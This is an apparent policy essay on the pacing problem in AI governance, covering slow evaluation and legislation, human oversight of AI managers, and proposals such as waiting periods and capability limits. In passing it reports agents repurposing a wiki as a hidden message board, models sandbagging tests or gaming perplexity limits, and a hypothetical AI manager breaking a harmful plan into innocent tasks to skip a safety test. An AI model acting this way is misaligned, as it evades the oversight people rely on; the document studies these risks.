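The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The term spread through *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant, a legal scholar, thinks the problem has two parts. Many laws are written as if the technology they regulate will stay roughly the same, so they fit it less well as it changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to revise laws. Faster AI progress makes laws outdated sooner, even if these institutions get no slower.

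David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

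A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but would not resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because it could still pass a law about the wrong problem, such as the dust raised by early cars. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. For AI, that might mean a rule that an agency can amend without a new vote in the legislature.

The dilemma applies when AI directs work inside a company. In the first month of a trial, the company could easily return to human managers, but nobody would know much about the effects. After two years the effects would be clearer, but few people might remember how to run the projects themselves. If the company also made faster progress during those two years, more generations of AI would have passed before anyone could judge the experiment.

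### Noticing a change

Outsiders depend mostly on AI companies to tell them about a change. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

Companies can be slow to notice problems themselves. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons were missing from those chats for 11 months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. In other cases, the public learns of a problem later than the company does. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language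 wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before the public did.

A legal deadline for reporting incidents helps in the second kind of case but not much in the first, because the clock normally starts when the company discovers the incident. Under a 15-day deadline, a company that took 11 months to notice a fault would still be on time if it reported the fault two weeks later.

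### Testing a model

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how long outside evaluation can take. METR (2026), a review of an 11 February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, is dated 12 March, 29 days after the report. METR's review of another February report, on the risks of automated research, came out on 8 May, at least ten weeks after the report. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's 14 August report, publishing one review after 67 days and the other after 83.

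Depth of study explains little of the difference between those last two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their 67-day review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The 83-day review drew on METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. Some of the time in each case probably went on scheduling and on giving Anthropic a chance to ask for redactions. Even in the longer assessment, Brinsa notes, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and worked from records and interviews instead.

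The May review shows how a shorter interval can reduce the evidence as well as the time. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded because, since the model's release, its own tests had found that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. Evidence of this kind accumulates only while people use a model. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply.

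Evaluators can work faster if they accept a less certain answer. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks, and said it would need to develop additional hard tasks to find one.

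Writing harder tests also takes time, and the tests become obsolete as models improve. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, models had reached the top of the company's best task-based tests, so the company was less confident in its low estimate of the risk from automated research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If every advance makes a set of tests useless, then with a shorter interval evaluators must replace their tests more often as well as run them faster.

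Government testers face the same limits. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models by arrangement with developers, so the time they get varies. In 2024 they published their first joint test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release. They had tested it before release, so the delay affected the public rather than the testers. Testing time at companies may also have shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days.

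In 2026 the US government gained time by asking companies to hold models back. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their hacking abilities. Requests like these give governments more time to act before the public uses a model, but not before the company uses it internally.

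### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text. They added rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

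Most of the EU AI Act's duties started after the Act entered into force. Bans on a few practices applied from 2 February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce the developers' duties with fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If an advance comes every six months, at least four will have followed such a model by then, and its developer may have withdrawn it.

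The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys. The first date is more than six and a half years after the law was first proposed.

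California was much quicker. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature's earlier debate over SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, helped speed up the process. SB 53 took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

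Both state laws set reporting deadlines much shorter than any likely interval between advances. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Acting on a report takes longer, because officials have to investigate and, if they want a fine, may have to prove their case in court.

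### How many advances a delay covers

A company that makes one advance every six months would make one every 4.9 months if its research labour doubled. A tenfold increase, which only automation is likely to produce, would shorten the interval to 2.6 months.

An 11-week assessment that starts on the day of an advance leaves about 15 weeks to act on its findings if the next advance comes after six months, and about ten weeks if it comes after 4.9 months. If it comes after 2.6 months, only two or three days remain, so almost any delay would push the findings past the next advance. These figures allow no time for redactions or for officials to read the assessment.

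The next table makes the same comparison for laws. Most measures in one draft US bill would start eighteen months after the bill passes.

| Delay | Length | Advances at one every 6 months | At one every 4.9 months | At one every 2.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 months | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| A law with a late start, after passage | 18 months | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 months | 4 | 4 | 8 |
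| AI Act, proposal to duties for general-purpose models | 51 months | 9 | 10 | 20 |
| AI Act, proposal to most high-risk rules | 79 months | 13 | 16 | 30 |

The 4.9-month column differs little from the six-month one. A law that arrives 16 advances late is not much worse than one that arrives 13 late, because lawmakers could not have had the current models in mind in either case. So if AI direction only doubles research labour, it makes a fairly small difference to lawmaking, which was already far too slow to deal with models one at a time.

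The table also assumes that the faster pace lasts. After a one-off gain, the interval drifts back towards six months. In the earlier example, a single doubling of research labour gives about 3.4 advances in 18 months instead of 3. A single tenfold gain gives about 4.7, well short of the 7 in the table. A legislature would face 7 only if AI kept adding to research labour.

### Stages that can overlap

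Some stages can overlap. Lawmakers can debate general duties before evaluators finish testing the latest model, and a regulator can hire staff before its powers take effect. Evaluators can start on an unfinished version of a model, as METR did with an early version of Mythos Preview, though they still have to check the final version.

Several evaluation teams can also work at once. If an advance came every 11 weeks and each assessment took 11 weeks, a single team would always be busy and would fall behind after its first delay. A second team would prevent the backlog, but each assessment would still take 11 weeks, so the public would learn about one model at about the time the next arrived. More staff would shorten an assessment only if they could divide the work between them.

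The longest stages mostly have to follow one another. A regulator cannot enforce a duty that has not taken effect, and a company cannot fully prepare for a duty until lawmakers have agreed on it. Suppose a government needs 1 month to notice a change, 3 to evaluate it, 12 to agree on a rule, 12 to bring the rule into force and 6 to enforce it for the first time. These stages take 34 months in sequence, or 31 if evaluation takes place during the debate over the rule. The 3 months saved are half the interval between advances at the old pace and a little over one interval at the fastest.

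Overlapping standards work with lawmaking carries its own risk, as the AI Act shows. The Commission asked the standards bodies to start work in 2023, before the Act had passed. They still finished too late for companies to prepare, and the high-risk rules were delayed by 16 months. An AI system directing the drafters might have saved some of that time by finding disagreements earlier, but it could not have done much to shorten the meetings where dozens of companies and national bodies had to settle them.

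### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect the doubling in the pace of progress described earlier. For the doubling to count, automated research or engineering must be a plausible cause of much of it, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

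Even a system that directed Anthropic's researchers very well would not meet the first test, because the researchers would still be doing the work. It might meet the second by doubling the pace of progress, though the company would have to decide whether directing people counts as automating research.

Anthropic introduced the pace test during the period the August report covered. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since its last report, and Cotra dates the policy to July. In its May review, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before research was fully automated. The policy therefore suited the situation better by summer than it had in spring. But outsiders learned slowly how close the company was to the threshold. The table counts from 15 July, the date of the models that METR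 reviewed.

| Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 30 | Anthropic puts its acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | 103 | Anthropic warns investors that it may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | 110 | Anthropic says this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | 113 | METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold |
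| 10 November | 118 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR published its finding 113 days after 15 July. The first 28 days passed before METR's access began on 12 August. The assessment took the longest, with 78 days of access, and METR published a week after the access ended. Some of the initial wait follows from Anthropic's rules, since its reports cover events only up to about a month before publication, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If METR had already been working inside the company, the delay could have been four weeks shorter.

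The 113 days between 15 July and METR's publication are about 60% of an interval if advances come every six months. But METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which would shorten the interval to three months. At that rate, the company would have made about one and a quarter advances in those 113 days. The models under review were no longer its best by the time the public could read the review. The August report had disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

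Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The public also knew from August that AI research at Anthropic had sped up significantly. These facts don't support the conclusion that Anthropic crossed a dangerous threshold in July and hid it for four months. The public did learn late that the true figure might be 1.97 rather than comfortably below two, a small difference that matters because the rule takes effect at two.

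Anthropic's announcement of 10 November is harder to assess. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that it did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

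Acting on a forecast makes sense when the available measurements describe finished research, because a threshold can't give any warning otherwise. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see its basis, and Anthropic removed forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's assessment. The filing did not name the future models or give a date. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

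### Rules that need no rewriting for each model

The number of advances matters less if lawmakers don't have to respond to each one. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days applies to next year's model as much as to this year's. So do rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause and rules that protect employees who report dangers. If most AI rules can take this form, a government has to go through the slow process of lawmaking only once.

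There is good evidence that such rules can last. The EU adopted a directive on liability for defective products in 1985, before most Europeans had used a computer, and kept it for about four decades. Since the 1930s, US law has required companies that want to sell shares to the public to provide a prospectus, and Anthropic made the statements about its threshold in one. Securities law has nothing to do with AI safety, but it produced the most direct public statement about the pace of Anthropic's research. A company that stayed private would have had no such duty.

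General rules still need a definition of whom they cover, and the definition can go out of date. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic (2026) concedes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

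If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years and one month. If software progress doubles in speed, that will take just over one year. Laws that apply above a compute threshold would still cover the largest companies, because they keep training larger models. Smaller companies could reach today's most dangerous capabilities while staying below the threshold, and faster software progress would let them do so sooner. A regulator that can adjust the threshold itself could keep up better than a legislature. The European Commission has this power under the AI Act. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

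The AI Act also shows that a general rule can leave a large gap. Its first draft regulated uses, which in principle made it independent of any particular technology. But developers cannot list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so lawmakers had to add a new part for such models midway through the process. The 1985 directive needed revision too, partly because it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The replacement that the Commission proposed in September 2022 applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, more than four years later.

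Liability also works less well when advances come quickly. It works best as a threat, because a company that expects to pay for harm will try to prevent it. But if nobody knows how courts will treat a new kind of harm, the threat is vague until the first cases end. Six advances would arrive during a three-year lawsuit at the old pace, and about 14 at a pace of one every 2.6 months. And no payment can undo a catastrophe that kills many people or costs more than the company is worth.

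None of these rules directly addresses a faster progress cycle. A doubling in the pace of research harms nobody by itself, so it isn't an incident that must be reported within 15 days, and no one could sue over it. California's three-monthly summaries come closest, because they concern the internal use of models. But they go to the state, not the public, and at the fastest pace in the table, roughly one advance would occur between summaries. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act don't specifically require a company to report how much of its researchers' work an AI system assigns, so a company could meet every deadline in all three while its AI systems took over the direction of its research.

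## Whether people who carry out an AI's instructions can still understand and stop the work

Regulators may not learn through SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act that an AI system has taken over directing a company's research, but the researchers who receive its instructions would know. The hopeful view of AI direction depends on these people to notice problems, refuse bad instructions and tell others. The evidence supports this view best for people who understand the whole project, can pause it and can speak without losing their jobs. People who get one small task at a time may refuse work they know is wrong, but they will often have no way to recognise it.

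Workers probably give governments more time by telling outsiders about a project than by refusing tasks. Suppose an AI system is directing work on a model that the company will release in September. If an engineer refuses a task in March, the system can give it to someone else and lose a day. If the engineer instead tells a regulator who would otherwise have learned of the project at its release, the regulator has six more months to act.

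### What outsiders can see

Large building projects leave traces such as permits, requests for grid connections and sites visible in satellite images, whether a person or an AI directs them. An AI system directing such a project would also have to advertise jobs and order equipment, as the agents running the Stockholm café and the San Francisco shop did on a small scale.

A project staffed by robots would need the same permits and electricity as one staffed by people, but an inspector can also question people. Their answers matter most when there is little other evidence. For example, a research group can start taking its experiments from an AI system without hiring anyone or buying chips, so from outside it looks the same as a group whose researchers choose their own.

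### When staff have objected

Staff objections helped to change OpenAI's conduct in March 2026. The company had agreed to a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing a contract without explicit safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that one research scientist wrote publicly that the deal was not worth it. Within days, OpenAI was renegotiating, and the new terms ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and restricted the use of purchased data, such as phone location records.

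The staff deserve only part of the credit, because customers protested too. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that some customers cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude. Legal experts also questioned how enforceable the new restrictions were. Still, the company changed course quickly under pressure that came partly from its own employees.

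The Google and OpenAI employees who signed an open letter had advantages that people under an AI manager might lack. The deal was in the news, so everyone could see what it was for. Employees could also find out that others agreed with them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories as saying that pressure on the companies works only "if none of us know where the others stand". They were also objecting to the terms of a contract, which a company can rewrite in a weekend, rather than to the pace of its research.

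*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary. But Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can restrain managers who disagree with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the signatories thought no company could realistically slow down alone, which limits what the staff of any one company could achieve.

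Speaking out can also be risky. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, as The Hill reported. Six of them stayed anonymous. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed something odd while following an AI system's instructions would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

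### Too many instructions to check

A company might appoint a person to oversee the AI manager. How much that person could follow depends on the span of control, organisation researchers' term for the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues also apply the idea to oversight, asking how many AI agents an expert can watch without becoming too tired or missing too many errors. They expect critical tasks to need closer and more expensive oversight than routine ones.

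An AI manager could direct far more people than its human overseer could. Suppose it gives 300 people five instructions each per day, and each instruction takes two minutes to check. In an eight-hour day, the overseer could check 240 of the 1,500 instructions, or 16%. A second AI system could pick out the most important instructions to check, but the overseer would then depend on that system's choices.

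The 300 workers could make up for this if each of them questioned instructions that looked wrong. But Tomašev and colleagues describe an authority gradient, in which junior people do not challenge a much abler superior, and this makes such questioning less likely. A researcher who has lost ten arguments with an AI manager may not object again, even when the AI is wrong.

Experiments on advice suggest that people's failure to catch an AI's mistakes is a serious problem. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and secretly controlled whether an optional AI assistant answered correctly. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the AI was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In one experiment with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according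 to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they received immediate feedback and a small payment for right answers. They still accepted most of the wrong advice. Researchers working in their own field might do better than volunteers solving puzzles. But researchers rarely find out within seconds whether an instruction was good, and refusing an instruction takes more courage than ignoring advice.

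### Orders that nobody questions

People who accept an authority develop a zone of indifference, a range of instructions that they carry out without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about long chains of AI agents, in which each agent passes on a slightly mistaken request because it breaks no rule. They want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request looks odd in context. Human workers in the chain could do the same if they know enough of the context to notice that a request is odd.

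Some people seem willing to follow pointless orders from an AI. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait for a signal. The signal came after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Yet 64.3% of participants obeyed when they read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, almost the same as the 63.9% who obeyed when another person had chosen it.

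People resist more when an order is plainly wrong. *Employees adhere more to unethical instructions* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants, who were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The researchers attributed part of this difference to how much of a mind people thought the supervisor had.

People may also resist more than AI agents do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, researchers gave 975 people written instructions on how to report die rolls and paid them to comply. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half refused. One AI model complied with the same kind of request 79% of the time and three others 98%, though explicit warnings against lying reduced these rates. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and people rather than AI systems wrote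 the instructions. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the hopeful view, because it suggests that a company that replaced its staff with agents could lose many of the refusals its staff would have made.

But everyone in that experiment could see that a false report was a lie. An AI manager can divide a harmful plan into tasks that all look innocent. For example, a system trying to meet a release date might ask one person to move a safety test to next month because the machines are busy, and ask another to approve a checklist that marks the test as "scheduled". The company would then release the model without the test, although nobody was told to skip it. Either person might have objected if they had seen both messages.

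### Life under an algorithm

Workers already have years of experience with simpler automated managers. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting their choices and recommending actions, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. Workers resist, individually and together, with tactics that range from workarounds to organising and legal action, so people managed by an algorithm are not necessarily passive. However, the review describes workers defending their own autonomy, and someone who fights an unfair schedule may never ask what the work is for.

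Disputes with a system can also wear people down. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people about AI systems at work. Five of them had systems that directed what they did or made recommendations that everyone expected them to follow. These workers had to explain themselves when they departed from the system, but not when they followed it. Crew members at a chain store obeyed their system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to working as they liked. Ignoring a system slows it down, but doesn't help anyone understand its plan. Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

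One of the crew members also missed talking to managers and colleagues. This loss matters for oversight because people who each see a fragment of a project can understand the whole only by sharing what they know. In *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues (2023) found in five studies with 3,153 participants that people became less inclined to help others when algorithms did management tasks. In their field experiment, described in TUM School of Management's *The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (2024), about 1,000 gig workers wrote advertising slogans for a van-rental company. Workers guided and evaluated by an algorithm then offered other workers about 20% less advice, and worse advice, than those with a human manager. Their slogans were about as good, so a company that measured only output would not have noticed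 the difference.

In another of the studies, the effect appeared when an algorithm helped to evaluate workers but not when it helped to schedule them. Regular contact between colleagues also seemed to protect against it. If a company let an AI system plan its research but had people judge one another's work and meet to discuss it, the company might therefore lose little of the conversation that helps staff notice problems.

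Workers with good reason to complain may also complain less if their manager is an AI. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people make iron pickaxes in the video game Minecraft over three ten-minute rounds. A manager rated each attempt, and the rating set the pay. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, and an AI manager that followed rules based on human principles paid 18 cents. The people under the AI did not feel less fairly treated or less motivated. When a human manager could see the AI's recommendations, a disappointing rating bothered workers about as much as one from a human manager alone.

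Workers' motivation and sense of fairness both fell under a second AI manager that paid only 11 cents, so there was a limit to what they would accept. They could not talk to one another and spent only about 40 minutes in the experiment, so real employees might react sooner. But if staff take an AI manager's decisions less personally, a regulator that waits for complaints may hear about problems later than it would under human managers.

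Bargaining power also affects whether an objection has any effect. Most participants in the workshops behind *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) were reluctant to use AI stand-ins for managers, at least in some situations, but admitted that they had little power to resist. One participant expected refusals to succeed where talent is scarce. Top AI researchers and electricians on data centre sites are scarce today, but they may not stay scarce for long if agents take over more of the research or AI coaching makes workers easier to replace.

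### Which human roles buy time

Keeping a person in the work gives governance more time if that person can see what the work is for, has the authority to halt it and can safely tell an outsider. An engineer meets these conditions if they understand a model's whole safety evaluation and can delay its release for two weeks, and if the company cannot punish them for doing so or for calling a regulator. Two weeks is much shorter than the 11 weeks METR spent at Anthropic, so being able to call a regulator may matter more than being able to delay the release.

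Someone who approves 240 instructions a day, or carries out five without seeing the plan behind them, only appears to check the AI system's work. This can do harm if it leads a regulator to believe that people are in control. Lee and colleagues describe workers who remain accountable for outcomes after an AI system has been given the authority to decide. A company could likewise name a responsible person for every project but let the AI system make all the decisions.

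Companies have a reason to prefer the weaker role, because staff who understand a project and can stop it will sometimes stop it by mistake. An experiment could show how much control companies would give up by choosing it. With the staff's general consent, a company would plant harmless faulty instructions among those its AI manager sends out, such as one that would quietly drop a required safety test. Some staff would see the full plan and could pause the work, while the others would see only their own tasks. The company would record how many faults each group caught, how long it took to report them to someone who could stop the project, and whether the project stopped.

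About 70 planted instructions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 20% and 42% in the advice experiment. If the staff with the full plan caught most of the faults and stopped the work within days, the AI's dependence on people would be giving governance more time. If both groups carried out nearly all the faulty instructions, people would be slowing the work without controlling it.

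## Proposals to slow the cycle or speed up oversight

Staff who follow an AI system's instructions may not be able to stop its mistakes, so governments need other ways to gain time, either by slowing the progress cycle or by speeding up oversight. According to one forecasting model, the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily would add days or weeks. Requiring companies to wait two or three months before using each new model in research might add about four months in total. Agreeing on rules in advance could save a government around two years, provided officials noticed in time that the rules should take effect. Nobody seems to have estimated how these measures would affect AI direction of human work on its own, but some of them would slow progress whether AI did the research or directed the people doing it.

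### Six weeks without pretraining

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive favoured slowing AI development but rejected stopping it (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He set out five principles for AI legislation and several voluntary steps towards them. One step was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

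A day later, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Delaying pretraining by six weeks sets progress back by only days because research continues. Anthropic's staff can still run small experiments with their existing models, and the new model can include whatever they have found by the time pretraining starts in January. The company mostly loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, the work staff do in 42 days with the old model would have taken about 39.6 days with the new one, so they would lose 2.4 days. If it would have doubled the pace of research, they would lose 21 days.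 This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, and Lifland thinks even that model slightly underestimates the delay.

Amodei's essay predates the estimate and judges the six-week delay by a different standard. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose a good part of its lead while governments gain almost no extra time. Even if the delay barely slows research, it also gives the company's security staff six more weeks before they have a new model to protect.

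One commenter on that post, RogerDearnaley, objects that besides delaying a training run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The estimate of two to three days covers only the pretraining delay. Moving researchers could slow progress more, especially if they were good at choosing experiments.

### Waiting before using a new model

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could then extend. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones.

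| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All the figures come from versions of the same model, so their rough agreement does not confirm them. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

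The wait adds more time than the pretraining delay because the loss recurs with every new model. Each loss is shorter than the wait itself, though, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days of work with the old model would equal 40 days with the new one, a loss of 20 days. Over six generations, the loss would be 120 days. On the same assumptions, a 14-day wait would lead to a total loss of 28 days.

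Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six generations would add only 84 days. Amodei had earlier written that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposals would not add that much time. A longer wait might add enough. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

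A waiting period would also bar a company from using its newest model to plan its researchers' work. But researchers would still talk to the model during safety tests, and an auditor could hardly tell whether one of them had gotten an idea for an experiment from it.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a version that is easier to enforce. The company would file a hash of each new version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, so the auditor could later confirm which version was running without holding a copy. Until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that the new one could counter, the auditor could permit early use. The auditor would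 have to check that tests were really tests, but would not have to decide whether a conversation counted as advice or as an instruction.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the company releases the model to the public. He reasons that a company unwilling to risk a public release should not take the greater risk of letting the model help build its successor (AdamYedidia, 2026, *Dwarkesh on public model release*). In the earlier example of a model finished in January and released in April, a 60-day wait starting in January would let staff use the model for research in March, before outsiders had seen it. Under Patel's rule, staff would have to wait until June, which would give outsiders two months to examine the model first. But a company in a hurry to use a model in research would then have a reason to release it before its safeguards were ready.

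### Limits on capability and on computing power

GovAI recommends a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. This would act more directly on the interval between advances than any other remedy. If a regulator held companies to 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a company that had been improving twice as fast would take six months instead of three to gain seven points. The regulator would not need to know whether AI direction, automation or extra chips had caused the acceleration.

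Such a limit would need a good measure, however. Errors of a few points are normal on the Epoch index, so a company could break the limit without knowing, or appear to break it by chance. A company might also make a model underperform on the official tests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until developers can understand and monitor AI behaviour much better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other limits. For example, a company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, which would raise its perplexity on ordinary text and make it look weaker than it was. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements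 made after pretraining. Combining several measures would make the limits harder to game.

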